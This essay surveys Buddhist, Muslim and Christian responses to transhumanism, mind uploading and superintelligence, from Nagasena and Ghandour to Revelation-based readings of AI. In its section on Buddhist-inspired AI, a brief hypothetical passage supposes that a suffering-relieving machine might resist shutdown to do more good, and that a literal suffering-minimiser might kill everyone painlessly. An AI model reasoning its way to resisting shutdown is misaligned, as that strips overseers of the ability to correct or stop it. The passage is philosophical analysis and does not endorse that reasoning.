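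Buddhists have discussed a similar question for about two thousand years, because they believe in rebirth without a soul. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nagasena says that the one who is reborn is neither the same as the one who died nor another. He compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another. If someone lights two lamps from the first, there is no need to ask which has the real flame.

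Hughes uses this idea to answer the philosopher Susan Schneider. She argued that if the self is a pattern, as many transhumanists believe, radically changing the pattern destroys the self, so people who want radical enhancement are unwittingly wishing for suicide. Hughes replies that we should think of the self as a process, with no essence to destroy. On this view, the woman has no self to lose when she uploads.

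But by the same reasoning, she loses most of what she hoped to gain. If she has no lasting self, no self of hers can live for ever, and she has no special reason to want her own life to continue rather than someone else's. Borrmann objects that endless life with one's identity intact contradicts the Buddhist aim of escaping the delusion of selfhood. Hughes largely agrees, saying that people who picture themselves dancing at the end of the universe in an indestructible body have not yet grappled with the problem.

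If Tormen is right that consciousness is more than a pattern in the brain, the upload might experience nothing, and the doctrine of no-self doesn't explain away that loss. A traditional Buddhist would then say that the company had killed the woman and built a good imitation of her, and that her stream of consciousness had gone on to another birth.

Even if the upload were conscious, she might have given up something valuable. Buddhists regard a human life as a rare opportunity, since humans suffer enough to want liberation but not so much that they can't practise. Raymond Lam, a lay Buddhist from Hong Kong, writes for Buddhistdoor Global that transhumanist solutions "seem to lock us into samsara". He makes an exception if people could still practise in their upgraded bodies. He also notes that the stars will die and black holes will evaporate, so no upload could last for ever. Uploading would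 therefore only postpone the next rebirth, though perhaps for a very long time.

Buddhists have a story about such a postponement. After his enlightenment, the Buddha wanted to teach his two former meditation masters first, but learned that they had just died. Commentators explain that the masters had gone to realms where beings have minds but no bodies and live for aeons, and that they could not hear him there. He considered this a great loss for them. According to Borrmann, LaTorra similarly ranks uploading as a blissful state that falls short of liberation.

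The woman would gain time. Hughes told Eskow that he wants to live "until I'm so enlightened I don't really care about continuing my life", which he expects to take a while. He added that someone committed to serving others could serve them for another hundred years.

Whether her wish to upload is craving depends on why she has it. The Buddha named craving for existence as one of the three kinds of craving, and wanting to upload so as never to die is an almost perfect example. Ted Peters raises this problem when he asks LaTorra whether Buddhist transhumanists prefer detachment or the satisfaction of attachments. But Buddhists don't treat every wish to live longer as craving. Tibetans have practices for lengthening life, and bodhisattvas, the ideal figures of Mahayana Buddhism, choose to keep returning to the world to help others. The woman could test her own wish by imagining the company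 telling her that the scan can't work. If she could accept this and get on with her remaining years, her wish probably wasn't craving.

Few customers would pass that test, but few heart patients would be untroubled to hear that surgeons could not operate, and that doesn't lead Buddhists to refuse heart surgery. It is up to the patient to work on craving, before or after the operation.

Hughes distinguishes the ethics of monks and nuns who seek enlightenment from that of most lay Buddhists in Asia, who try to live well for a better rebirth. Uploading is much closer to the hope for a better rebirth than to the search for enlightenment. Prisco, who wants to keep his individual awareness, similarly advises Westerners to live rightly, improve a little in each existence, and leave the question of nirvana until they reach it. Transhumanists and Buddhists can therefore share many aims for the next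 life, or the next thousand years, while disagreeing about the final aim.

### Could a mind enter a machine?

The Dalai Lama, the most prominent leader of Tibetan Buddhism, discussed computers at his first conference with Western scientists in 1987, in remarks reprinted in Phayul's *Computers and The Buddha Nature*. He said that each moment of consciousness must come from an earlier one, and that matter can help cause it but can never be its main cause. A chess program is therefore not conscious just because it beats its programmer.

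The Dalai Lama left open the possibility that a computer could have a mind. In an exchange with the biologist Francisco Varela, quoted in New Savanna's *Could the Dali Lama Reincarnate in a Computer?* (2016), he found it "very difficult to say that it's not a living being". In his view, a computer could not produce consciousness, but an existing stream of consciousness might enter one, as Buddhists believe it enters an embryo. Visionary Fiction Alliance's *Visionary Fiction and Transhumanism, Part 1* quotes him as saying that he could not rule this out if the physical conditions and the karma were right. He said we would have to wait and see, but didn't explain what to look for. If he is right, people who hope to upload their minds could not count on living on in the machine, because the stream that entered it might not be theirs.

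The scholar Elaine Lai writes in Religion News Service's *Will the next dalai lama be a machine?* that the Dalai Lama later joked that a future Dalai Lama might be reborn as a machine. In October 2025 more than 120 people, including monks, nuns and researchers from Google DeepMind, met near his home in Dharamsala, India, to discuss minds and AI. The Dalai Lama's website, in *Mind & Life Dialogue XXXIX* (2025), reports that the philosopher Shaun Gallagher warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a chatbot that says it feels compassion is only producing words. When the Dalai Lama, then 90, received the participants, he talked about debate, critical thinking and the welfare of others, but did not return to the question of machine minds. His most detailed remarks on it are therefore nearly forty years old.

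Tibetan monasteries may not be typical Asian institutions, because their leaders have worked with Western scientists for decades. Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, a monk from a Tibetan monastery in southern India, told the Dharamsala meeting that AI cannot love but can help us love better. In April 2026 he spoke with an Oxford researcher in a podcast, *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI* (Sangpo and Green 2026).

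### A monastery that prepares for superintelligence

Soryu Forall, an American Zen monk, leads the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) in rural Vermont. He thinks the drive to build superintelligence has become a fanatical religion, which he calls "data-ism" in The Soul of AI's *Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom*. He wants to build an "Artificial Wisdom" to restrain and guide AI. Many AI experts listen to him and attend his retreats, according to *États-Unis. Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"* (Lowrey, 2023), the French version of a profile from *The Atlantic*.

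A sympathetic post, *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, describes the monastery's aim as producing saints who can grasp the risk that AI will end humanity. It argues that nobody wants extinction, yet the people racing to build AI seem unable to stop, and that monasteries have sometimes trained people to act with unusual virtue. The diagnosis is reasonable, but it is less clear that a few dozen people trained in Vermont could change what large companies do unless some of them ran those companies.

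In the letter *The High Control Dynamics at MAPLE*, a former resident who lived there for more than three years alleges that it is a "high-control group" in which Forall makes every important decision, residents are exhausted from lack of sleep, and some leave with severe psychological problems. The writer also credits the training with lasting friendships, freedom from addictions and deep spiritual experiences. This is one person's account, though the writer also spoke with dozens of other former residents.

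According to the same letter, MAPLE hopes to build a superintelligence that will "turn the world into a monastery", and residents joked that this would mean making Forall's mind into an AI god. If that is the plan, it has a problem even if every allegation of harm is false. Someone must decide what counts as wisdom before building it into a machine, and a community that leaves such decisions to one teacher has little protection against his mistakes.

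### Building AI on Buddhist ideas

Other Buddhists want to influence the existing AI industry. In 2022 Chris Scammell took a job at the AI safety company Conjecture and moved into a Tibetan Buddhist monastery in London. He later co-founded the Buddhism & AI Initiative, which launched publicly in August 2025. Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025) reports that the initiative is mapping how Buddhism and AI affect each other and trying to bring Buddhist principles into AI development. In July 2025 the translation project 84000 held a weekend workshop in San Francisco, where AI researchers and Buddhist scholars discussed how teachings on mind and non-harming could guide AI, according to 84000's *Bridging Buddhist Wisdom and AI Ethics*.

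Several of these proposals start from the bodhisattva's vow to free all beings from suffering. *Why Buddhism and AI?* describes a public conversation soon after ChatGPT's release, when the American Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield asked Sam Altman whether the vow could underlie AI. Altman joked that Kornfield should write ten pages of values for the system. The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, a research institute in Nepal, defines intelligence itself as care, meaning the ability to notice stress, respond to it and relieve it. Lai finds this definition productive but warns against idealising Buddhism as a peaceful alternative to the technology companies.

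A machine built to follow the vow literally could be dangerous. Since the 1950s, philosophers have objected to any ethics that aims only to minimise suffering, because the surest way to do that would be to kill everyone painlessly. Traditional Buddhists have a good answer, since they forbid killing and believe that the dead are reborn and go on suffering. Engineers who adopted the vow without the belief in rebirth would have only the rule against killing, and would have to make sure the machine followed it.

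A machine built on the idea of no-self might still resist being switched off. It would not cling to a self or fear death, but if it wanted to relieve suffering, it could reason that it would relieve more by staying on. Hughes uses the same argument for living another hundred years.

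## How have Muslim scholars judged transhumanism and superintelligence?

Most Muslim scholars who have written about transhumanism are sceptical of it. Kam (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, describes them warning against confusing technological progress with divinity. Muslims believe that God alone decides when anyone dies, and that he will raise every human being from the dead and judge what each of them did. The person judged must therefore be the same person who acted, whereas Buddhists can doubt that there is a lasting self to preserve. A few Muslim scholars think the sceptics have misread their own tradition.

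Islam has no pope or council whose rulings on transhumanism or superintelligence would bind all of its roughly two billion followers. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's legal opinion, and another scholar may give a different one. Some governments run religious offices that issue opinions, but Muslims in other countries need not follow them.

The scholars also ask different questions. Jurists ask what Muslims must, may or must not do. According to *Transhumanism as a Challenge for Islamic Law* (Kurnaz, 2025), Sunni jurists work mainly from the Qur'an, the example of the Prophet Muhammad, the consensus of scholars and analogy with settled cases. Theologians ask whether trying to escape death is compatible with believing in one God who decrees everything. Philosophers ask what a self is and whether a machine could have one. Their answers affect each other. If philosophers concluded that an uploaded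 mind was not the original person, jurists would have to treat destroying someone's brain to upload their mind as killing them.

### The ideas they argue from

*Fitra* is the original nature or disposition with which God creates human beings. According to a famous hadith (a report of what Muhammad said or did), every child is born with it, and parents then make the child a Jew, a Christian or a Zoroastrian. Fitra in this sense is mainly a readiness to recognise God. Sceptics of transhumanism often make the much bigger claim that it also covers the human body and its limits.

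*Khalifa* means a deputy, successor or steward. In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he is placing a khalifa on earth, and most Muslims today take this to describe humanity's role. Like the Catholic idea of stewardship, this role can be a reason to leave the human body alone or to improve it, depending on what God wants.

In the Qur'an's ninety-fifth chapter, God says he created the human being "in the best form." *Artificial Intelligence on the Axis of Religion*, an article in the journal of Diyanet, Turkey's religious affairs directorate, uses the verse against people who would reduce humans to matter.

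*Taklif* is moral and legal accountability before God. A person becomes accountable on reaching puberty with a sound mind, and from then on must pray, fast and obey the rest of the law.

The *maqasid* are the higher aims of Islamic law. The usual list, which the jurist al-Shatibi developed in the fourteenth century, consists of the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Modern scholars use these aims to judge inventions that no early text mentions. The aims can support some transhumanist technologies and count against others. A drug that prevented dementia would protect life and intellect, while an artificial womb might make a child's lineage unclear.

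### The case against transhumanism

Baharudin, Yusoff and Waipin (2025), three scholars at the University of Malaya, make the sceptical case in a Malay-language article, *Peningkatan Teknologi dalam Era Transhumanisme Menurut Perspektif Islam*. They begin by separating treatment from enhancement. They welcome artificial limbs, gene therapy for inherited disease and brain implants for neurological disorders, because Muhammad taught that God sent down no disease without also sending a cure. But when a healthy person wants a neural implant or a child with an unusually high IQ, some scholars count this as changing God's creation, which Satan vows in the Qur'an to make people do.

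Baharudin and colleagues cite two Malaysian opinions along these lines. The national fatwa committee ruled against human cloning and against genetic modification for non-medical purposes. The mufti's office for the federal territories objected to removing the wrinkles that normally come with old age. The office was worried about deception and vanity, so its objection does not necessarily extend to ending ageing itself. A drug that really made someone younger would not deceive anyone about their health.

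Their most serious charge is that people who want to abolish weakness and live forever are trying to seize an authority that only God has. They quote the Qur'an's teachings that nothing happens to believers except what God has decreed, and that everyone on earth will perish. They also warn of a subtle kind of *shirk*, the sin of treating anything as God's equal, in which people depend on technology more than on God.

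If God decrees every death, nobody can take that decision from him, and a patient whom doctors save has lived because God willed it. The fault in transhumanism must therefore lie in what people intend rather than in what they might achieve. The belief that one has a right never to die, and that science will secure it, conflicts with Islamic belief. But someone who takes a drug to slow ageing and leaves the result to God is much harder to distinguish from any other patient. Baharudin and colleagues accept that Muslims should make an effort and trust God with the outcome, so they need a further reason to call this particular effort excessive.

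Other sceptics base their case on human nature. In the Yaqeen Institute's *Immortality on Earth*, Tamim Mobayed responds to Bostrom's remark about a "half-baked" human nature by saying that God made humanity with a purpose. Anke Iman Bouzenita appeals to the soul, which in her account leaves the body in sleep, returns on waking and departs for good at death. She objects that transhumanists treat this mystery as something a hard drive could store. She thinks Muslims could reasonably stop engaging with that side of transhumanism at this point.

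### Ghandour's defence

Ali Ghandour, a Muslim theologian at the University of Hamburg, answers Mobayed, Bouzenita and two other critics by name. In *Beyond Muslim Concerns About Transhumanism* (2025), he argues that longer life, better bodies and even immortality are compatible with some Muslim theologies, but not all.

He first objects to sentences that begin "Islam says". He writes that before the nineteenth century, scholars credited an opinion to a named person or school, never to Islam as such. Critics who set "Islam" against transhumanism have usually picked one opinion and left out the rest. The complaint is fair, but finding a medieval scholar who held an unusual view also doesn't show that the view is right, only that a Muslim could hold it.

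Ghandour next rejects the idea of a fixed human nature, arguing that humans evolved and have been improving themselves since they first wore clothes and used fire. Where scripture seems to conflict with this, he applies a rule from the theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210). If a conclusive proof from reason contradicts the apparent meaning of a text, a Muslim should read the text metaphorically, because reason led people to accept the text in the first place. On the opposing side, Baharudin and colleagues also cite al-Razi, for the view that changing God's creation includes changing the purpose he gave it.

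Evolution is good evidence that the human body has changed, but it doesn't show how the body ought to change next. It also doesn't refute the sceptics' best version of fitra, because a Muslim can accept that humans descend from earlier apes and still believe that God gives each child a disposition to know him.

Ghandour is more persuasive on "the best form". Some early commentators thought the verse described a particular man in Mecca rather than humanity. Those who applied it to everyone took the phrase to mean upright posture, balance, beauty, or youth and strength. Youth and strength fits the next verse, in which God reduces the human being to "the lowest of the low", which several early authorities took to mean old age. If they were right, a treatment for ageing would give people back the best form. But the verse after that makes an exception for those who believe and do good, and believers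 also grow old, so other commentators have taken "the lowest of the low" to mean hell.

He also points out that Muslim law already requires or recommends changes to the body, including circumcision and trimming the nails. He could have added that a well-known hadith lists both among the practices of fitra, so fitra can't mean leaving the body exactly as it was at birth.

Ghandour disputes Bouzenita's claim that Muslims must be dualists, showing that Muslims have disagreed about the soul for more than a thousand years. Abu Bakr al-Asamm, who lived in the eighth and ninth centuries, denied that humans have a soul. Al-Baqillani, a leading theologian who died in 1013, thought the soul was only the attribute of being alive. The Andalusian mystic Ibn al-Arabi, who died in 1240, held that a conscious being always needs a body, in the next life as in this one. The Qur'an's vocabulary leaves room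 for such views. Canopy Forum's *What distinguishes humans from AI robots?* explains that it mostly uses *nafs* for the person and *ruh* for the breath of life. Not all of these views help people who hope to upload their minds, however. If Ibn al-Arabi was right, a mind running as software would still need a body of some kind.

### Paradise, Noah and the thousand-year life

In the second half of his paper, Ghandour argues that Muslims have always wanted what transhumanists want. In one hadith, a voice tells the people of paradise that they will never again be ill, die or grow old. In others, they keep growing more beautiful, their sweat smells of musk, and they visit a market where they can choose a new appearance. Ghandour says that someone reading the first hadith out of context could mistake it for a transhumanist text. He adds that nothing in the Qur'an or the Prophet's example explicitly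 forbids seeking such things on earth.

A verse he cites himself shows the weakness of this argument. He mentions the milk and honey of paradise to show how former luxuries became ordinary groceries, but the same verse also promises rivers of wine, which Muslims may not drink on earth, so something can be good in paradise and still be forbidden here. The hadiths do establish that endless youth and health are not bad in themselves, which counts against any Muslim who, like Pope Leo, thinks that people need their limits in order to love.

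Ghandour also points to long lives in this world. Noah lived for centuries, and according to the medieval scholar al-Nawawi, most scholars believed that the holy man al-Khidr was still alive. Ghandour thinks it inconsistent to admire long life in al-Khidr and condemn it in everyone else. Sceptics can reply that God gave al-Khidr his long life and al-Khidr did not take it for himself. But Muslims also say that God gives people their medicines, so the sceptics must also explain which means of prolonging life God approves.

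Ghandour's last argument is that nobody can play God. The Qur'an describes people who would each like to live for a thousand years, and adds that this would not save them from punishment. He infers that such a life is conceivable and would not affect God's judgement. He is right on both points, and a very long life would therefore not threaten God. But the people in the verse are greedy for life because they dread what follows it, which suggests that wanting a very long life often isn't good for the person who wants it.

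He reads the Qur'an's stories of creation, prophets and paradise as myths, meaning narratives that express a community's values, not reports of fact. As he acknowledges, most Muslims believe the Qur'an is God's own speech, and many will reject his reading for that reason. Treating the stories as myths also weakens his case about paradise. If they record what people in the eighth century longed for, they are poor evidence that God approves of those wishes. His arguments about the soul and "the best form" are unaffected, because they rely on what respected commentators and theologians wrote.

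### "Muslim, Not Supermuslim"

Ghandour deliberately sets aside social and economic objections, but Syed Mustafa Ali, who works on computing at the Open University in Britain, thinks those are the ones that matter. In *Muslim, Not Supermuslim*, Ali (2024) attacks an earlier book by the philosopher Roy Jackson, whom Ghandour supports. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Jackson (2020) complains that secular transhumanists have excluded religion, especially Islam, from the debate. He wants Muslims to join it and to draw on the poet Rumi and the philosopher Ibn Rushd as well as the Qur'an. His favourite thinker is Muhammad Iqbal, a poet and philosopher of British India, whose ideal of the Perfect Human he compares with Nietzsche's superman and with the transhuman.

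Ali thinks Jackson is fitting Islam into somebody else's project. When Jackson writes that "we want Islam to be taken seriously", Ali asks who "we" are, and who, if not transhumanists, is supposed to take Islam seriously. Ali argues that Muslim mystics meant something different by the Perfect Human, a person whose heart God has purified and who remains finite. He says Jackson has pushed his analogies too far, which Jackson himself wonders about.

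In a note, Ali adds that any religious undercurrents in transhumanism come from strands of Judaism and Christianity, so anyone who wants to bring Islam into conversation with it must first describe Islam in those terms. He cites the historian David Noble, who traced Western enthusiasm for technology partly to a Christian hope of recovering the perfection Adam lost in the Fall. Muslims believe that God forgave Adam and that nobody inherits his sin, so they have no lost perfection to recover.

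Jackson's book contains better evidence for this than Ali seems to notice. Jackson proposes four affirmations for a future Muslim Transhumanist Association, which Ali quotes in full. They begin with the renewal of creation, "including humanity", then cover growth in every dimension of human life, and end with technology that "will empower us". The Christian Transhumanist Association's Affirmation of 2016 has the same opening, much the same second point and the same phrase about technology. Jackson has replaced Christ with Muhammad as the guide and added some Arabic terms. This is what one would expect if Ali were right, though it doesn't make the affirmations false, and a Muslim might sincerely agree with all four.

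Ali's main thesis, which is much more sweeping, is that transhumanism is a new form of white supremacy, in which an old division between Europeans and people they considered less than human gives way to one between the enhanced and the merely human. He cites a 2013 survey in which 85.4 percent of transhumanists described themselves as white, but the makeup of a movement doesn't establish its purpose. He treats Indian transhumanists as exceptions that prove the rule, speaking a regional dialect of a white language, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against him. The Vatican's theologians share his worry about a new hierarchy, which is reasonable whether or not one accepts his thesis.

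### Faruque's answer to Kurzweil

In *Immortality through AI?* (2026), Muhammad Faruque, a philosopher at the University of Cincinnati, praises Kurzweil's concern for health and longer life. But he disputes Kurzweil's "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern of information.

Kurzweil accepts that an electronic copy of a living person's brain would be conscious but would be a different person. He thinks the original person would survive if engineers replaced the brain bit by bit, even though the finished brain would be just like the copy. His reason is that gradual replacement preserves continuity, as it does when living brains constantly replace their own materials.

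Faruque's reply relies on the idea, which Islamic philosophers developed over centuries, that people know themselves by presence. People know a tree through a perception or thought that represents it, but they don't need a representation of themselves to be aware that they exist. The philosopher Ibn Sina (d. 1037) imagined a man created in mid-air, with his limbs apart and sensing nothing, and argued that this man would still know that he existed. On Faruque's account, such awareness comes before every particular thought and is the basis of the self. Computers only process representations, so he concludes that no algorithm could reproduce consciousness and no copied pattern could be a person.

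If Faruque is right about presence, consciousness is more than information processing, but it doesn't follow that a machine can't have it. A complete description of the signals in a human brain would also leave out presence, yet people are conscious. He needs to explain why presence accompanies signals between neurons but could never accompany signals between chips. He observes that future computers will still work by moving electric charge, only faster, but one could say something similar about larger brains.

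Other Muslim philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from much the same sources. In *Islamic Classical Theism and the Prospect of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Enis Doko of Ibn Haldun University in Istanbul argues that Muslims who hold the classical view of God should be open to AI with real mental states, whether or not they believe in a separate soul, and he gives an argument for each case. A later article, *From Combination to Individuation* (Doko, 2026), draws on Ibn al-Arabi and the seventeenth-century Persian philosopher Mulla Sadra, including Sadra's account of knowledge by presence, to argue that a conscious machine is metaphysically possible. Appealing to Islamic philosophy, like appealing to Western philosophy, therefore won't settle whether machines can be conscious.

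Faruque also thinks Kurzweil leaves out most of what makes a life go well. Kurzweil treats enhancement as a personal choice, whereas Faruque sees the self as closely connected to society, nature and God. This objection would apply even to a man who lived for 500 years in perfect health but cared about nobody, and it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

### From the mind to the heart

Mohammed Gamal Abdelnour, who teaches at Al-Azhar University in Cairo, thinks Muslims have worried too much about whether AI can match the human mind. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (2025), he wants them to think about the heart. In the Qur'an, people understand as well as feel with the heart, or *qalb*. God speaks of people who "have hearts with which they do not understand", and revelation comes down upon Muhammad's heart. On this view, a machine that reasoned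 better than any human would still lack the organ of moral and spiritual knowledge.

Abdelnour doesn't prove that a machine could never have a heart in this sense, and he offers little to persuade a doubter. His practical advice is more convincing because it concerns what AI does to the people who rely on it. He treats thinking as a form of worship because the Qur'an repeatedly tells people to reflect, so handing it over to a chatbot may harm someone even if the chatbot's answers are correct. He warns that trusting an AI's guidance as absolute could become what the theologian al-Ghazali called hidden shirk.

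Abdelnour does not want Muslims to reject AI. As God's stewards, they have to develop the world as well as protect it. He recommends three tools from Islamic law. *Ijtihad* is independent reasoning by qualified scholars about new cases. *Maslaha mursala* allows them to pursue a public benefit that no text mentions, such as better medical diagnosis. *Sadd al-dhara'i* allows them to block something permissible because it is likely to lead to harm. The last two will often conflict, since the same system might improve diagnosis and expose patients' secrets, and Abdelnour gives no rule for choosing between them. The rest of his proposal depends on people reforming their hearts, but he leaves the question of how they are to do this for later work.

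According to Abdelnour, the theologian Shoaib Malik has raised the question of whether a superintelligence could meet the Qur'an's challenge to doubters to produce a chapter like it. Muslims regard the doubters' failure as a sign that the Qur'an comes from God. A superintelligence might write better than any human, but Malik considers the possibility that it would fail too, which would strengthen the traditional claim. He also mentions an old theory that God prevents challengers from succeeding, in which case the machine's literary talent would not matter.

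### The angels' question

In the Quran, God announces that he will place a khalifa on earth, and the angels ask why he would choose a creature that sheds blood when they already praise him. *Answering Divine Love* (2023), by Yusuf Çelik, treats this as the first time anyone asked what makes humans special. A superintelligence would raise the question again, because it would surpass humans in intelligence and power.

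In the Qur'an, God teaches Adam the names of all things, which the angels do not know. Premodern Sunni commentators therefore held that humans are distinct because they have a kind of knowledge and are stewards of the earth. Çelik thinks neither would still make humans distinct if a superintelligence arrived, since it would know more than humans and could manage the planet better.

He finds a more durable answer in Ibn al-Arabi, who held that God created the world out of a love of being known. Humans are distinctive in how fully they can answer that love. They answer it partly by imitating divine virtues that defy ordinary logic, such as forgiving someone who has done nothing to deserve it, and partly through their fragility and need, which let them turn to God.

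This position is better than insisting that machines will never be very clever, because no benchmark result can overturn it. But sparrows are fragile too, so the argument has to rest on humans being both fragile and able to choose mercy. Çelik doesn't claim that the gap is permanent. He thinks a superintelligence would already answer God's love in part, but would have to make progress in these virtues before it could answer as well as humans do.

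His argument also creates a difficulty for Ghandour. If people answer God best through their weakness, each enhancement that removes a weakness might make them less able to answer him. A defender of enhancement could again point to paradise, where people love God without being ill or afraid.

### An implant for prayer

Serdar Kurnaz, a professor of Islamic law at Humboldt University in Berlin, put several practical cases to a seminar in Qatar in April 2025. One was about a brain-computer interface that helps people memorise the Qur'an for prayer, according to *The Enhanced “Transhuman Muslim”* (2025), a report by CILE, the research centre that hosted him.

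Muslims recite from the Qur'an in Arabic in each of the five daily prayers. This might be very hard for a new convert who knows no Arabic, and a device that put the words in her memory would help. A jurist can start from the principle that things are permitted unless there is a reason to forbid them, and Kurnaz suggests that the device could be allowed as a *rukhsa*, a concession to someone in difficulty.

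Surgery to give her an implant would also raise a problem, because Muslims regard the body as entrusted to them by God. As Kurnaz explains, Islamic law permits surgery such as an organ transplant only out of necessity. The chapter she must recite in every prayer has only seven verses, and jurists already make allowances for people who can't learn it, so an operation for this purpose alone would be hard to justify. A headset would avoid the problem, as would an implant she already had for a medical reason, such as damage from a stroke.

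Her prayer would probably be valid, because she would wash, form the intention to pray and recite with her own voice. A robot imam, which Kurnaz also discussed, is a very different case. It could recite perfectly, but it can't lead the prayer because it has no intention and can't be ritually pure.

Kurnaz worries more about effort and reward. Memorising the Qur'an is an act of devotion, and the device would do much of the memorising. In one hadith, a person who recites with difficulty receives two rewards. The convert might therefore pray correctly with the device but miss the double reward that her slower neighbour receives. She could answer that she would use the time she saved to learn what the words mean.

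A brain implant that made a Muslim more intelligent would not change her religious duties. Taklif, or accountability under Islamic law, requires a sound mind but not exceptional intelligence, so a genius owes the same five daily prayers as anyone else. If a fault in the implant left her unable to reason, a jurist would presumably excuse her until someone fixed it, as the law excuses people who are asleep or insane.

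Mind uploading is a far harder case. Kurnaz cites the fifteenth-century Ottoman jurist Molla Khusraw, who linked accountability to the soul's intellect and described the stages of its development. A digitised mind might therefore be accountable, if it had a soul. Yet it could not wash before prayer, fast during Ramadan or walk around the Kaaba in Mecca. Kurnaz asks whether a virtual imitation of these acts would make them meaningless. A jurist could excuse the upload from duties it was unable to perform, but it would then be a Muslim with hardly any religious practice.

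Radical life extension raises fewer problems of this kind, because the person keeps a body. It would mostly mean more of the same obligations, though the pilgrimage to Mecca would still be due only once. Someone accountable from the age of 15 who died at 80 would have to perform about 120,000 daily prayers, and someone who lived to 300 about 520,000. People too old and frail to fast may feed the poor instead, but a 300-year-old with the body of a young adult would not qualify for this exemption.

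## Why do some Christians and Muslims read superintelligence as a sign of the End Times?

Theologians and jurists mostly ask what people may do with a new technology, but some believers ask how it fits into prophecies about the End Times. Christians who do this rely above all on Revelation 13, and Muslims on reports of what Muhammad said about the Dajjal, a deceiver expected to appear before the end of the world. Neither source mentions intelligent machines, so interpreters have to match features of AI to ancient descriptions, as earlier interpreters did with other inventions.

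### The beast, the image and the mark

In Revelation 13, a beast rises from the sea, recovers from a fatal wound and rules every nation for forty-two months. A second beast, from the land, makes fire fall from heaven and persuades people to make an image of the sea beast. It gives the image breath, so that the image can speak and bring death to everyone who refuses to worship it. The second beast also makes everyone take a mark on the right hand or forehead. Nobody can buy or sell without the mark, which is the sea beast's name or the number of its name, 666. Many Christians identify the sea beast with the Antichrist, a word that comes from the letters of John and doesn't appear in Revelation.

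Christians who expect all this to happen literally, and soon, mostly follow dispensationalism, a Protestant scheme that divides history into eras. John Nelson Darby, an Anglo-Irish preacher, developed it from the 1830s, and the notes in the *Scofield Reference Bible* (1909) spread it across America. Its timetable comes from the Book of Daniel, where an angel speaks of seventy "weeks", which dispensationalists read as seven years each, or 490 years in total. They think the first 483 years ran until the time of Christ, when God paused the count because Israel had rejected Jesus. They expect the count to resume after the rapture, when the Antichrist will make a seven-year treaty with Israel, break it halfway through, and rule for the remaining three and a half years, the forty-two months of Revelation 13. Christ's return and thousand-year reign then follow, as in Hal Lindsey's timetable.

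This scheme gives believers a reason to watch technology. No Roman emperor could have checked every purchase on earth, so anyone who takes the verse about buying and selling literally must assume that something will one day make such checks possible.

| Text | What happens | What interpreters match it to |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel 12:4 | Knowledge increases at the time of the end | The speed of progress in AI |
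| Revelation 13:7 | The beast rules every nation | AI that watches whole populations |
| Revelation 13:13–14 | False miracles deceive people | Deepfakes |
| Revelation 13:15 | An image speaks | Chatbots, avatars and robots |
| Revelation 13:15 | People who refuse to worship die | Autonomous weapons |
| Revelation 13:16–17 | Nobody can trade without the mark | Digital money and AI identity checks |

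Endtime Ministries, an American prophecy ministry, makes some of these matches in *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI’s Spiritual and Societal Risks*, from June 2026. To support the match with Daniel, it cites estimates that human knowledge once doubled every century and may now double in days or hours. The ministry admits that the Bible does not mention AI, and says only that such technologies "could provide tools that future world leaders may utilize". That claim is hard to deny, but it also applies to older technologies such as the telephone. In *AI’s Power to Destroy National Governments*, the ministry connects a warning from Western intelligence agencies about AI cyberattacks with a move toward global government.

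The verse in Daniel about knowledge increasing is a poor guide to when the End Times will come. Francis Bacon put it on the title page of his *Great Instauration* in 1620 because he thought the voyages and discoveries of his day fulfilled it, and knowledge has increased in most generations since. The speaking image in Revelation is a more striking match for AI, since a statue that could hold a conversation seemed impossible for most of history. But unlike ChatGPT, that image represents a particular ruler and demands worship.

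Even if a technology matched the prophecy of the mark of the beast perfectly, that would show only that the means to fulfil it now exist. The technology could exist for years and never be used that way. Popular preachers often leave out that, in the usual dispensationalist scheme, the mark appears only after the rapture. A dispensationalist who is still here and worries that a phone app is the mark can therefore conclude that it isn't.

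### Barcodes, chips and a computer in Brussels

In the 1970s a story spread among American Christians about a giant computer in Brussels, nicknamed "the Beast", that would assign a number to every person on earth. The computer did not exist, and the story seems to have started with a Christian novel and some mock newspapers that promoted a film.

Some Christians next suspected that barcodes were the mark of the beast. An American barcode has pairs of thin guard bars at the start, middle and end that resemble the bars for the digit 6. Mary Stewart Relfe's *When Your Money Fails* (1981) linked them to 666, the number of the beast. George Laurer, the IBM engineer who designed the code, said the resemblance was a coincidence, like the six letters in each of his three names. Barcodes then spread to nearly everything in the shops, and nobody had to worship anything to buy the goods. Suspicion moved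 on to implantable microchips, which hardly anyone bought, and in 2021 to Covid vaccines.

Interpreters seldom said they had been wrong. They could say that each device had prepared people for the real mark, then turn to the next one. Other believers lost interest. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife remembers sermons about the mark and films such as *A Thief in the Night*, and says that many people had given up such speculation by the turn of the millennium. The theologian thought it was gone for good until it "resurfaced in Silicon Valley".

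These beliefs can lead people to leave their jobs. In 2012 a coal company in West Virginia began using a hand scanner to record its miners' hours. Beverly Butcher, an evangelical who had worked there for more than 35 years, refused to use it because he feared a connection with the mark of the beast. The scanner's manufacturer said he could use his left hand, since Revelation mentions the right. Butcher retired instead. A federal agency sued the company for religious discrimination, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld an award of more than half a million dollars. The case depended on whether his belief was sincere and whether the company could have accommodated it, not on whether his reading of Revelation was correct.

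### From the pulpit in 2026

*AI Has a God Problem*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Higgins, 2026), describes a sermon at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. The pastor, Joseph Hutchinson, began with Revelation and told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson, who has preached for about 50 years, says members had been asking him about AI and that he hears more anxiety about it than about war or the economy.

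Hutchinson thinks that when other people predict doom, his listeners conclude that "the preacher must have been right". But engineers who predict doom have reasons that don't depend on the Book of Revelation, so their warnings are not evidence for his reading of it.

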